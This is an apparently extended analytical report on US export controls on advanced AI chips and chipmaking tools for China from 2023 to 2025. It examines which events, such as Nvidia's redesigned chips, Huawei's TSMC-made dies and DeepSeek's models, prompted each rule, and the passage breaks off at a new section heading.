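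The strongest evidence about what prompted any part of the October 2023 rule points to the A800 and H800. The press had linked the plan to the A800 in June, officials named both chips when they announced the rule, and BIS removed the exact condition that the chips had avoided. An American company, Nvidia, prompted this change by deciding to sell redesigned chips to Chinese developers. BIS did not cite anything those developers had built with the chips.

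### Chinese companies buying and computing abroad

BIS also wrote that "credible open source reporting" had identified Chinese companies that used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and Chinese companies that were accessing and operating data centers outside China that contained such chips. It did not name the companies, the countries or the reports. This appears to be the first time BIS described overseas data center use in a chip rule.

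Neither practice necessarily broke the 2022 rule, which required a license for controlled chips going to China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in another country could often legally buy the same chips and keep them there.

In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a license for sales anywhere in the world to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It said it wanted to prevent Chinese companies from setting up servers abroad to continue training their models. This provision closely matches the reported use of subsidiaries, so the reporting probably affected the rule.

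BIS also extended the license requirement to many countries through which chips might reach China. *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted 43 additional countries and gave the example of Kyrgyzstan, whose chip trade had risen unusually fast. Most buyers in the countries without an arms embargo had a presumption of approval, so the main effect for them was that BIS would see who was buying.

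These measures depended on who received the chips. If an American or Malaysian company bought the chips and rented out time on them, a Chinese developer could use them without any sale to a Chinese company. After the 2022 rule, a public commenter had warned that Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS replied that it was "also concerned" and was still considering what to do.

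Officials already knew of this possibility. Lawmakers had urged BIS to act on it, and in June 2023 Fox Business' *US weighs new restrictions on AI chip exports to China* relayed a report that the administration was considering limits on leasing cloud services to Chinese AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Considers New Restrictions for AI Chip Exports to China* mentioned officials' concern about hardware leased from companies such as Amazon.

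In October, however, BIS only asked for comments on cloud access. It asked how a cloud provider could tell that a customer was developing a large model with both civilian and military uses, and whether to define such models by their number of parameters, training computation or training data. It also asked what providers would have to do to comply with a rule.

The law may have been a larger obstacle than the lack of evidence. In 2009 BIS advised companies that providing computing capacity over a network was not in itself an export of the computer, so a control on renting chips would have needed a different legal basis from a control on shipping them. It would also have needed a practical way for providers to check their customers' work. BIS later took up remote access in its interim final rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

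### Did Huawei's phone cause the rule?

On August 29, 2023, during a visit to China by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, found that the Chinese foundry SMIC had made its processor, as Asia Times reported. SMIC had used a 7-nanometer process, more advanced than US officials had wanted Chinese factories to achieve. The process was still a few generations behind those of the leading foundries in Taiwan and South Korea, according to Lim (2023) in *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*.

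Radio Free Asia (2023) reported that ten lawmakers, including the chairs of four House committees, asked the administration to explain how the companies had made the phone's chip despite the controls. At a House hearing on September 19, Raimondo said she was "upset" by the phone's launch but that the government had no evidence of Chinese production "at scale", according to Toh's *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*. On October 4 she told a Senate committee that the reports were "incredibly disturbing" and that "we need different tools" to enforce the controls. BIS released the new rules on October 17.

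The plan to tighten the chip controls came before the phone, though people understandably link the phone to the rule. Bloomberg Law reported the plan two months before the phone appeared and expected the rule in July.

The chip thresholds have little to do with Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC made the phone's processor in China for Huawei, so stopping exports of finished AI chips to China would not have prevented its production. BIS also exempted most chips for consumer products, and it did not mention Huawei or the phone when it explained in the rule why it was expanding the chip controls.

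There is a stronger case for the companion rule on chipmaking equipment, which BIS released the same day. CSIS wrote that this rule added several dozen types of equipment to the control list, most of them for making logic chips below 16 nanometers. Chinese media reported that SMIC had needed multiple exposures to make Huawei's processor with deep ultraviolet lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns. That method is slow and expensive, but it works with older machines than those leading foundries use for their best chips.

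BIS normally exempts a foreign-made product from its rules if American parts make up only a small share of its value. The October 2023 rule reduced the permitted share to zero for certain lithography machines, unless the exporting country already had an equivalent control. Most such machines come from the Dutch company ASML. Rhodium Group, a research firm, called the change a heavy blow to the ability of SMIC and another Chinese foundry to advance.

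Even these additions were mostly planned before the phone came out. CSIS said they were meant to match restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands had adopted under a January 2023 arrangement with the United States. Shortly before the release, The Standard's *US warned China of revised chip rules* gave the same purpose, along with closing loopholes in the AI chip controls. But the American limits on some deep ultraviolet machines were stricter than the Dutch ones, which the arrangement doesn't explain.

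If the phone changed any of the rules' text, it most plausibly changed the lithography provision. Officials had seven weeks between the phone's launch and the rules' release to revise it. However, they had been trying to hold back SMIC's advanced production since 2022, so they already had a reason to go further than the Dutch. The phone may also have made it politically harder to weaken the rules at the last moment. No public statement by an official establishes either effect, and the chip rule would very probably have looked much the same without the phone.

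The phone mattered more as evidence about an assumption behind the controls. Replying to a commenter who thought the 2022 rule had helped Chinese suppliers, BIS said it had tried to control "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make itself. It asked the public for specific information about what Chinese companies could now produce. If SMIC could make 7-nanometer chips cheaply and in large numbers, that assumption would weaken. Kirk Yang, a technology analyst quoted by Lim, doubted that it could and said Huawei was probably losing money on every chip.

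Robert Atkinson, president of a Washington technology think tank, made a related argument against the rules. He told Export Compliance Daily that American companies would lose profits they would otherwise spend on research, and that China would have more reason to develop its own products. The strength of this objection depends on how quickly Chinese companies could supply good substitutes.

To slow Chinese AI chip designers, BIS put two of them, Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List the same day, along with their subsidiaries, 13 organizations in all. Foreign foundries now needed a license to make chips for them. BIS also gave foundries a warning sign based partly on transistor count, which a foundry can check without knowing the customer's plans. If another company with a Chinese headquarters or parent ordered a chip with more than 50 billion transistors (the A100 has about 54 billion)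 and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry should assume that it probably needed a license unless it could establish otherwise.

These measures are a better example of BIS responding to Chinese technical ability than the phone is. They concern companies that were designing competitors to Nvidia's products, and BIS said it listed them because of their work on advanced computing chips.

### The H20 and Raimondo's warning

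Nvidia again responded by designing chips for the Chinese market. TweakTown named three, the H20, L20 and L2, and reported that Nvidia had postponed the H20's planned November launch.

The H20's TPP of 2,368 was 1.3% below the 2,400 limit, and its performance density of 2.9 was below the 3.2 limit. The chip therefore needed neither a license under 3A090 nor a notification. Its closeness to the TPP limit is strong evidence that Nvidia designed it around the rule.

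Nvidia's H20 used silicon the size of the H100's but offered only about 15% of the H100's speed. The large area helped keep down the chip's performance density, which is its processing power divided by its area. If the same processing power had been on less than 740 square millimeters, the density would have reached 3.2 and the H20 would have fallen under export control category 3A090.b.

BIS no longer limited link speed, and it had never limited how fast a chip could read its memory. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 the same link speed as the H100, 900 gigabytes per second. It also gave the H20 faster memory, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35 for the main version of the H100. The H20 was much worse than the H800 for training large models, but its fast memory made it well suited to running trained models.

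The October 2023 rule restricted processing power much more effectively than the 2022 rule. Nvidia had avoided the 2022 limits while keeping nearly all of the H100's processing power, but to avoid the 2023 limits it had to give up about 85%. A fixed limit also leaves permitted chips further behind the best ones as those improve. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit processing speed had doubled every 1.43 years. They estimated the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times before the changes of early 2026.

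Raimondo objected to chips that stayed just inside the limits. On December 2, 2023, she told a defense conference in California that if a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line that enables them to do AI", she would "control it the very next day" (Martin 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). She named Nvidia. She also asked Congress for more money, comparing BIS's $200 million budget to the cost of a few fighter jets.

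Raimondo's warning conflicted with the way BIS had written the rule. An official had described the thresholds as a "bright line". Exact thresholds let exporters know what they can sell, but they also let designers aim just under the limits. Raimondo was in effect telling companies to follow the rule's purpose as well as its numbers, although only the numbers were legally binding. At the October release she had promised updates "at least annually", which would have given Nvidia about a year to sell each new design. BIS did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, sixteen months after her speech.

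## Huawei's processors and the rules of December 2024 and January 2025

The October 2023 rule limited which finished AI chips Chinese companies could buy, but Huawei was selling its own Ascend processors as a substitute for Nvidia's. During 2024 it became clear that these processors depended on memory from South Korea and, in many cases, silicon from Taiwan. In the last seven weeks of the Biden administration, BIS restricted both, introduced worldwide licensing for AI chips, and put a Chinese developer of language models on the Entity List.

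### A Taiwanese die in a Huawei processor

In 2024 TechInsights, the research firm that had examined the Mate 60 Pro, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. It found a die made by TSMC, according to people familiar with the work cited in Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). A die is a single piece of silicon, and a processor may contain several. US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a license since 2020. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, according to a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*.

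A person familiar with the matter told The Japan Times (2024) that TechInsights informed TSMC about the die before publishing, and that TSMC then notified the Commerce Department. TrendForce's *TSMC Alerts U.S. to Possible AI Chip Violation Involving Huawei’s 910B* (2024) instead attributes the notification to an order TSMC had received for a chip resembling the 910B. Both accounts could be true, since a warning from TechInsights would have given TSMC a reason to check its orders.

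Officials may also have had their own suspicions. According to TrendForce, The Information had already reported that the department was investigating whether TSMC made AI chips for Huawei. Bloomberg reported that BIS and TSMC met in mid-October to discuss whether Chinese companies could be siphoning off TSMC's technology, according to heise online's *Surprise*. It is unclear from the public accounts who became suspicious first.

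The apparent intermediary was Sophgo, a chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin mining company Bitmain. Analysts cited in Particle News' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* estimated that Huawei had stockpiled nearly three million TSMC dies through Sophgo before TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* gives a lower figure. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

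The same Tom's Hardware article argued that TSMC's die belonged to the original Ascend 910, and that the Chinese foundry SMIC made the dies for the 910B and its successor, the 910C. The second claim is hard to accept. According to Notebookcheck, a later teardown found TSMC silicon in a 910C, and TSMC said it was the same die that the analysts had examined in October 2024.

The die was evidence of China's dependence more than its progress. Bloomberg Law read it as a sign that China still struggled to make enough advanced chips. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* put SMIC's 7-nanometer output in the low tens of thousands of wafers per month, although SMIC had once expected hundreds of thousands. With so little domestic production, two or three million diverted dies were a large addition to Huawei's supply.

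CSIS reports that in early November the US government ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips used in AI. The government gave the order by letter, which was fast but bound only TSMC.

### The foundry due diligence rule

On January 15, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule for the whole foundry industry. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the agency's October 2023 warning sign for foundries, set at 50 billion transistors, had not been enough. Some chips with fewer transistors still exceeded the limits in 3A090. A customer could also order a modest die and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts could forbid a foundry from examining the design files, which are a poor guide to a chip's performance anyway. Foundries had often relied on what the customer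 told them.

The new rule presumes the worst. If a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a more advanced one, BIS presumes that it is a data center chip under 3A090.a, the more tightly controlled class. The exporter then has to follow the licensing rules for that class, wherever the chip is going, unless it can rebut the presumption in one of three ways:

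- BIS trusts the designer. It named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, and no Chinese parent, also qualified if they gave the foundry information about themselves to pass on to BIS every quarter. From April 2026 they would have to apply for approval as well.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
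- A packaging company on a BIS list does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

For products without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Foundries can estimate the number of transistors on a die by multiplying its area by the number that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimeter. If a process fits 90 million and a customer orders a die of 300 square millimeters, the die has an estimated 27 billion transistors, which is under the limit. Two of these dies in one package have 54 billion, which is over the limit, so BIS cares who does the packaging.

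The rule would have made Sophgo's alleged scheme much harder. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have qualified as a trusted designer, and a large AI processor would have failed the transistor test. A front company in Taiwan with well-hidden owners might still evade the rule. To catch such companies, BIS gave foundries a vetting form with questions about whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it seems to be overpaying, and whether the final destination is only a freight forwarder.

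BIS wrote that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "is not hypothetical" and described the use of shell companies, but its explanation did not mention Huawei or the die. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), released the same day, covers 16 companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore, most of them with Sophgo or a related name. One reason BIS gave for listing them was that they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". It did not say that any of them had already supplied Huawei.

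This change has some of the strongest evidence of a trigger of any since 2015. Within about three months of the teardown becoming public, the US government had sent TSMC a letter, listed Sophgo, and written a rule that closely fits the reported scheme. BIS might have issued some kind of foundry rule anyway, since it wrote that it had concluded "over the past year" that the controls needed changing, and that companies had asked for clearer guidance on checking chips. But without the Huawei case, it is hard to see why BIS would have imposed a worldwide presumption so quickly instead of taking the much smaller step of lowering the transistor count in the old warning.

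### The control on high-bandwidth memory

An Ascend processor also needs HBM, and three companies dominate the market: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. According to CSIS, Huawei got its supply from these firms, mostly Samsung. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

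Memory speed limits what a processor can do. Suppose a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, take up 70 gigabytes. To write an answer for one user, the chip generally has to read all of them for each new token. If the memory delivers 1,400 gigabytes per second, the chip can produce at most 20 tokens per second, however fast it calculates. When the chip serves many users at once, each reading of the weights can produce a token for every user, but the memory then has to hold data for every conversation.

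On December 2, 2024, BIS released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which created a new control, 3A090.c, based on memory bandwidth density:

Memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the memory stack in square millimeters

An HBM stack with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter needs a license for export to China, with a presumption of denial for Chinese companies. BIS said every HBM stack then in production exceeded this figure. It used density because chip designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks.

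BIS also created a license exception for memory stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. It applies only if the supplier is from the United States or a close ally, the chip's designer buys the memory directly, and the memory goes straight to the packaging site. The finished product generally has to stay below the limits for AI chips as well. The countrywide control legally begins at a density of 2, but CSIS gives the starting point as 3.3, which matters more to many buyers because of the exception. Officials told CSIS that they meant to leave HBM2, a generation introduced in 2016, available for other uses. The exception doesn't cover the next version, HBM2E, which delivers roughly 410 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimeters, a density of 3.7.

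Memory already attached to a processor falls under the processor's own export limits. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20 in China with HBM3, while Huawei could not legally import the older HBM2E for its Ascend chips. CSIS expected this to give Nvidia a significant performance advantage over its Chinese competitors.

BIS gave an unusually direct reason for the control, citing a weakness in Chinese AI hardware. It wrote that Chinese-designed AI chips "rely upon imported HBM" and that it wanted to slow China's attempts to produce such chips itself.

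The TSMC die cannot have prompted the memory control, because Reuters had reported in late July 2024, months before the teardown became public, that new rules would probably cover HBM. Chinese companies had started preparing even earlier. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reported that Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying more of Samsung's HBM since early in the year. One source quoted in the article said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, according to Asia Times.

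This probably weakened the control a good deal, at least for the first year or two. When analysts opened the 910C in 2025, they found HBM2E from Samsung and SK Hynix. Both suppliers said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, so the memory may have come through other companies, from old stock, or both.

### Chipmaking tools and 140 new listings

BIS also tried to stop China from replacing these imports. The December package controlled 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools, and added 140 organizations to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). CSIS found that most of the 140 were Chinese equipment makers and their subsidiaries.

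Some of the newly controlled machines etch the deep, narrow holes that carry connections through a stack of memory dies, a step in making HBM. Others help with multipatterning, the repeated exposures SMIC uses to make its 7-nanometer chips.

BIS wrote two new foreign direct product rules to reach equipment made abroad. A foreign machine can now fall under US controls if it contains a single chip made with American tools, as almost any modern machine does. BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan, from some of these requirements.

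The evidence behind these measures was mostly about evasion of export controls. BIS said Chinese organizations of concern had continued to buy foreign-made equipment that depended on US technology. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others bought American tools through shell companies. SemiAnalysis accused SMIC of ordering machines for 28-nanometer production and using them to make 7-nanometer chips. BIS responded with eight new warning signs for exporters, including an order for advanced equipment from a plant that supposedly makes only older chips.

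BIS left CXMT off the Entity List, although it was China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory and one of two Chinese companies that CSIS thought had a credible path to advanced HBM. CXMT was a big customer for foreign equipment makers, and Japan reportedly argued against listing it, though this is unconfirmed. If CSIS's reading is right, BIS gave commercial and diplomatic interests more weight than the evidence of CXMT's potential.

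BIS tightened the rules for memory plants six weeks later. In December it had defined advanced memory using figures from an industry roadmap, but then found that companies' actual chips didn't match them. The January foundry rule lowered the density threshold from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, which extended the rules to plants the December definition had missed.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

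On January 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its broadest chip rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send chips classified under export category 3A090.a, or computers containing them, to any country. Its license exceptions and quotas divided countries into three tiers.

The top tier was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Companies based in these places could receive chips there without applying for a license. China and the other arms-embargoed countries were in the bottom tier, where license applications still faced a presumption of denial.

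Most countries, about 120, were in the middle. A buyer there could get up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per year, or about 1,700 Nvidia H100s, without a license. For larger orders, BIS set each country a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data center operators could qualify for more by meeting security requirements.

BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model, so a thief or a buyer would not need to repeat the training. The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for high-impact models. BIS exempted models with openly published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened the American control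 by publishing the weights of a strong enough model.

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes a new warning sign for companies that rent out computing power for training. This was a much weaker measure than a direct ban on Chinese customers renting chips abroad, which the rule did not include.

In the foundry rule two days later, BIS said the diversion problem behind the earlier rule was that Chinese organizations were trying to get chips through foreign subsidiaries, transshipment and data centers in other countries. It cited "open-source reporting" for the subsidiaries, as it had in October 2023. It did not say how many chips had been diverted or name any company or country.

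CSIS cited an investigation by The Information that found at least eight chip-smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. CSIS also noted that Nvidia's quarterly revenue from Singapore rose from under $1 billion in late 2022 to almost $8 billion by the third quarter of 2024, and questioned whether Singapore had enough electricity to run that many chips. The revenue figure is weak evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia records sales by the customer's billing address and ships many of the chips elsewhere.

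Smuggling through third countries is a good reason to license sales to those countries, but it explains the quotas less well, since they applied to honest buyers too. BIS said it also aimed to advance "U.S. technological leadership", and the quotas seem to have had more to do with keeping the largest data centers in the United States and allied countries.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model on December 26, 2024, 18 days before the announcement. Officials had even less time than that to respond. The rule's docket number, 250107-0007, appears to contain the date January 7, and the Federal Register's office posted the text for public inspection on January 10, according to a notice by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). Officials could have changed a sentence or a number in the twelve days between V3's release and January 7, but they could not have designed a worldwide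 licensing system and written the roughly 48,600 words that describe it.

The rule's contents don't look like a response to V3 either. The control on weights was meant to keep advanced closed models from other countries, while V3 was an open model that a Chinese company had already published. Training V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb, around a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek was also already well known, since CSIS had described it after the December rule as generally regarded as China's leading developer of frontier models. V3 therefore almost certainly had no effect on the rule's main provisions. Most of them were due to apply in May 2025, but shortly before then BIS announced that it would not enforce them.

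### The listing of Zhipu

On January 16, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security added the Chinese model developer Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List. Zhipu grew out of the Tsinghua University group that built GLM-130B, the language model trained on A100s in 2022.

BIS said the ten companies advanced China's military modernization "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It did not name a model, a contract or a military customer. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis, and the notice contains too little information to judge who was right.

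Unlike in 2022, BIS had listed a company whose main business was building language models, and it cited the company's AI research as the reason. This suggests that officials were paying more attention to Chinese developers, but not that a particular model prompted them to act.

The listing probably made less difference to Zhipu's supply of top AI chips than to its other purchases. Like any Chinese company, Zhipu already faced a presumption of denial for the best Nvidia chips. It now faced the same presumption for everything subject to US export rules, including ordinary hardware and software. Unlike Sophgo's listing, Zhipu's was not extended to additional foreign-made chips, and it did not stop people outside China from using Zhipu's models.

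## DeepSeek and the restriction of the H20 chip, January to May 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Nine days later, two members of Congress asked the new administration to restrict the H20, the most advanced AI chip Nvidia could still sell to China. The administration restricted it in April. This is the best-known case of a Chinese AI model apparently leading to a US chip control. DeepSeek probably contributed to the decision, but the government gave a different reason.

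### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, the model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces computation. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company wrote that it had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits.

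The training took 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek multiplied that by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, an estimate of the cost of renting the chips for one training run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs, and it also leaves out salaries and the cost of acquiring data. It is therefore misleading to compare the figure with the billions that American companies spend on AI, as some commentators did.

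The figures are consistent with each other. The roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations needed to train V3, spread over the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training stage, come to about 340 trillion per second for each chip. That is a third of the H800's rated speed on 16-bit numbers, which is ordinary for a large training run. This doesn't prove that the figures are right. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, pointed out in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens it was trained on.

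To cope with the H800's slow links, DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that the chips exchanged one set of results while calculating the next, which hid nearly all of the delay. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of 16-bit ones. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Gregory Allen relays the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that these methods are strong evidence that DeepSeek really used H800s, since they are ideal for chips with slow links.

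Nvidia may have helped DeepSeek with this work. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, told the Commerce Department in a letter that Nvidia's records showed its staff giving DeepSeek extensive technical support (House Select Committee on China, 2026). But two phrases he quoted from the records, about the efficiency of V3's training, appear word for word in DeepSeek's own published report, so those phrases, at least, don't show what Nvidia contributed.

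To make R1, DeepSeek gave V3's base version further training on questions with checkable answers, such as problems in mathematics and programming. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded each answer for being correct and properly formatted. The researchers then compared each answer with the whole group:

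Advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, it scores about +3.9. The training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones, so a rare right answer has a large effect.

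DeepSeek did not show R1-Zero examples of good reasoning, but the model's answers grew longer during training as it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For R1, DeepSeek added training to make the reasoning readable and improve other skills. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test. DeepSeek later estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $294,000, again assuming rented H800s.

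### How good the models were

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it did worse on factual questions in English and slightly worse than Claude on software engineering. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, thought V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. He considered R1 roughly equal to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, in December.

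V3's low cost also roughly fit the existing trend. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold each year. V3 was somewhat worse than the best American models of a year earlier, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so V3's cost was close to what he would have expected. Amodei supported stronger chip controls and had a reason to play DeepSeek down, but CSIS reached the same conclusion. Allen wrote that the improvement was expected and that the surprise was that it came from a Chinese company.

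By January 27, a week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's US App Store. That day, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value, about 17%, and the Nasdaq index fell more than 3%. Investors seem to have reasoned that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if strong models needed fewer.

In China, demand for the H20 rose at first. Reuters reported in February that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were ordering more H20s because of demand for DeepSeek's models (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). DeepSeek had made good models cheaper to run and free to download, so more companies wanted chips to run them on.

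### Had the controls failed?

Critics took DeepSeek's success as evidence that the export controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the market fall, argues that Chinese engineers look for better methods because they cannot simply add more of the best chips, while American companies with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently. It adds that China will have both the methods and the hardware if it later makes its own advanced chips.

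Some later evidence suggests that the controls changed what Chinese developers worked on. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied how often developers copied public code projects related to language models. Around major US policy events, weekly copying rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. Chinese research also shifted toward saving computing power after the 2022 controls. These findings are correlations that measure interest in open and efficient models, and they don't show that Chinese AI improved faster than it would have with unlimited chips.

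DeepSeek is also an odd example of chip scarcity, because its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. CSIS reports that only four other Chinese companies had as many. The H800's slow links clearly influenced V3's design, but Brookings made a much broader claim, and Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. DeepSeek also published many of its methods, so American companies with more chips can use them.

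Others argued that it was too early to judge. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* (2025), wrote that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023, because the H800 performed much like the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. Chinese companies were still using data centers they had filled before then. Heim and Huang expected the controls to matter more when companies had to replace or expand those data centers, and when they had to serve large numbers of users. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had already complained that the company's problem was "the embargo on high-end chips" rather than money. He estimated that the company needed four times as much computing power to get comparable results.

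Sam Winter-Levy said in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that a company with more chips can run more experiments, produce more training data and offer its best models to more people, however efficient its methods are.

This defense is flawed because supporters of almost any policy can say it needs more time. But Heim and Huang did predict that the controls would significantly hold back Chinese developers if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips for training.

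CSIS put more of the blame on mistakes in the first rule. According to Allen's government sources, officials in 2022 expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They thought Nvidia would need years to design a new product that exceeded only one of the two limits. They did not realize that Nvidia could change finished chips. Chipmakers build tiny electrical fuses into chips to switch off defective parts. Nvidia turned A100s into A800s by blowing fuses to slow their links. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023.

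RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds chip smuggling and poor oversight of TSMC to the list of gaps in the export controls. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) also says DeepSeek obtained its hardware partly because of "gaps and lags" in the controls.

These explanations depend on which chips DeepSeek had. The best-known estimate, from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, is that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips. The breakdown below, which CSIS attributes to SemiAnalysis, also includes the older A100s.

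| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a license |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until the 2022 controls |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

If the estimate is right, DeepSeek and its parent could have bought about five-sixths of their chips legally. But the estimate relies on anonymous industry sources, and people often misquoted it. Amodei corrected his earlier statement that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and Heim and Huang gave the figure as 50,000 H800s. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls.

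V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule failed to keep powerful training chips from Chinese companies, but poor evidence about the October 2023 rule, which couldn't remove chips already in China. The H20 was different because Nvidia could still legally sell it to China in January 2025.

### Why the H20 suited reasoning models

The H20 was a poor chip for training large models, but it could read its memory nearly 20% faster than the H100. When serving one user with a model that has 70 gigabytes of weights, memory speed limits the H20 to 57 tokens per second and the H100 to about 48. The difference matters little for a short reply, but a reasoning model may generate 10,000 tokens before it finishes, which would take the H20 about 175 seconds and the H100 about 209.

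Long answers also take up more memory, because a model keeps a record of the conversation that grows with each token. The chip has to read that record as well as the weights, and it can fit fewer long conversations into memory at once. This is why Heim and Huang described long reasoning as limited more by memory than by calculation. The H20 can lose its advantage when it handles many short conversations together, because its slow processor then becomes the limit.

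Training a reasoning model also involves running it many times. In each step of R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512 answers of up to 32,768 tokens each, a limit DeepSeek later doubled. Over 10,400 steps, the model produced about 5.3 million answers. Writing them is the same kind of work as answering users, so a chip that is good at running models can do a large part of this kind of training.

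BIS set the October 2023 limits before this method became important, and its December 2024 memory control did not cover memory already attached to an H20. By March 2025 several supporters of the controls, including Amodei and Somala, in *Ban the H20*, were asking the government to restrict the chip.

### From letters to a license requirement

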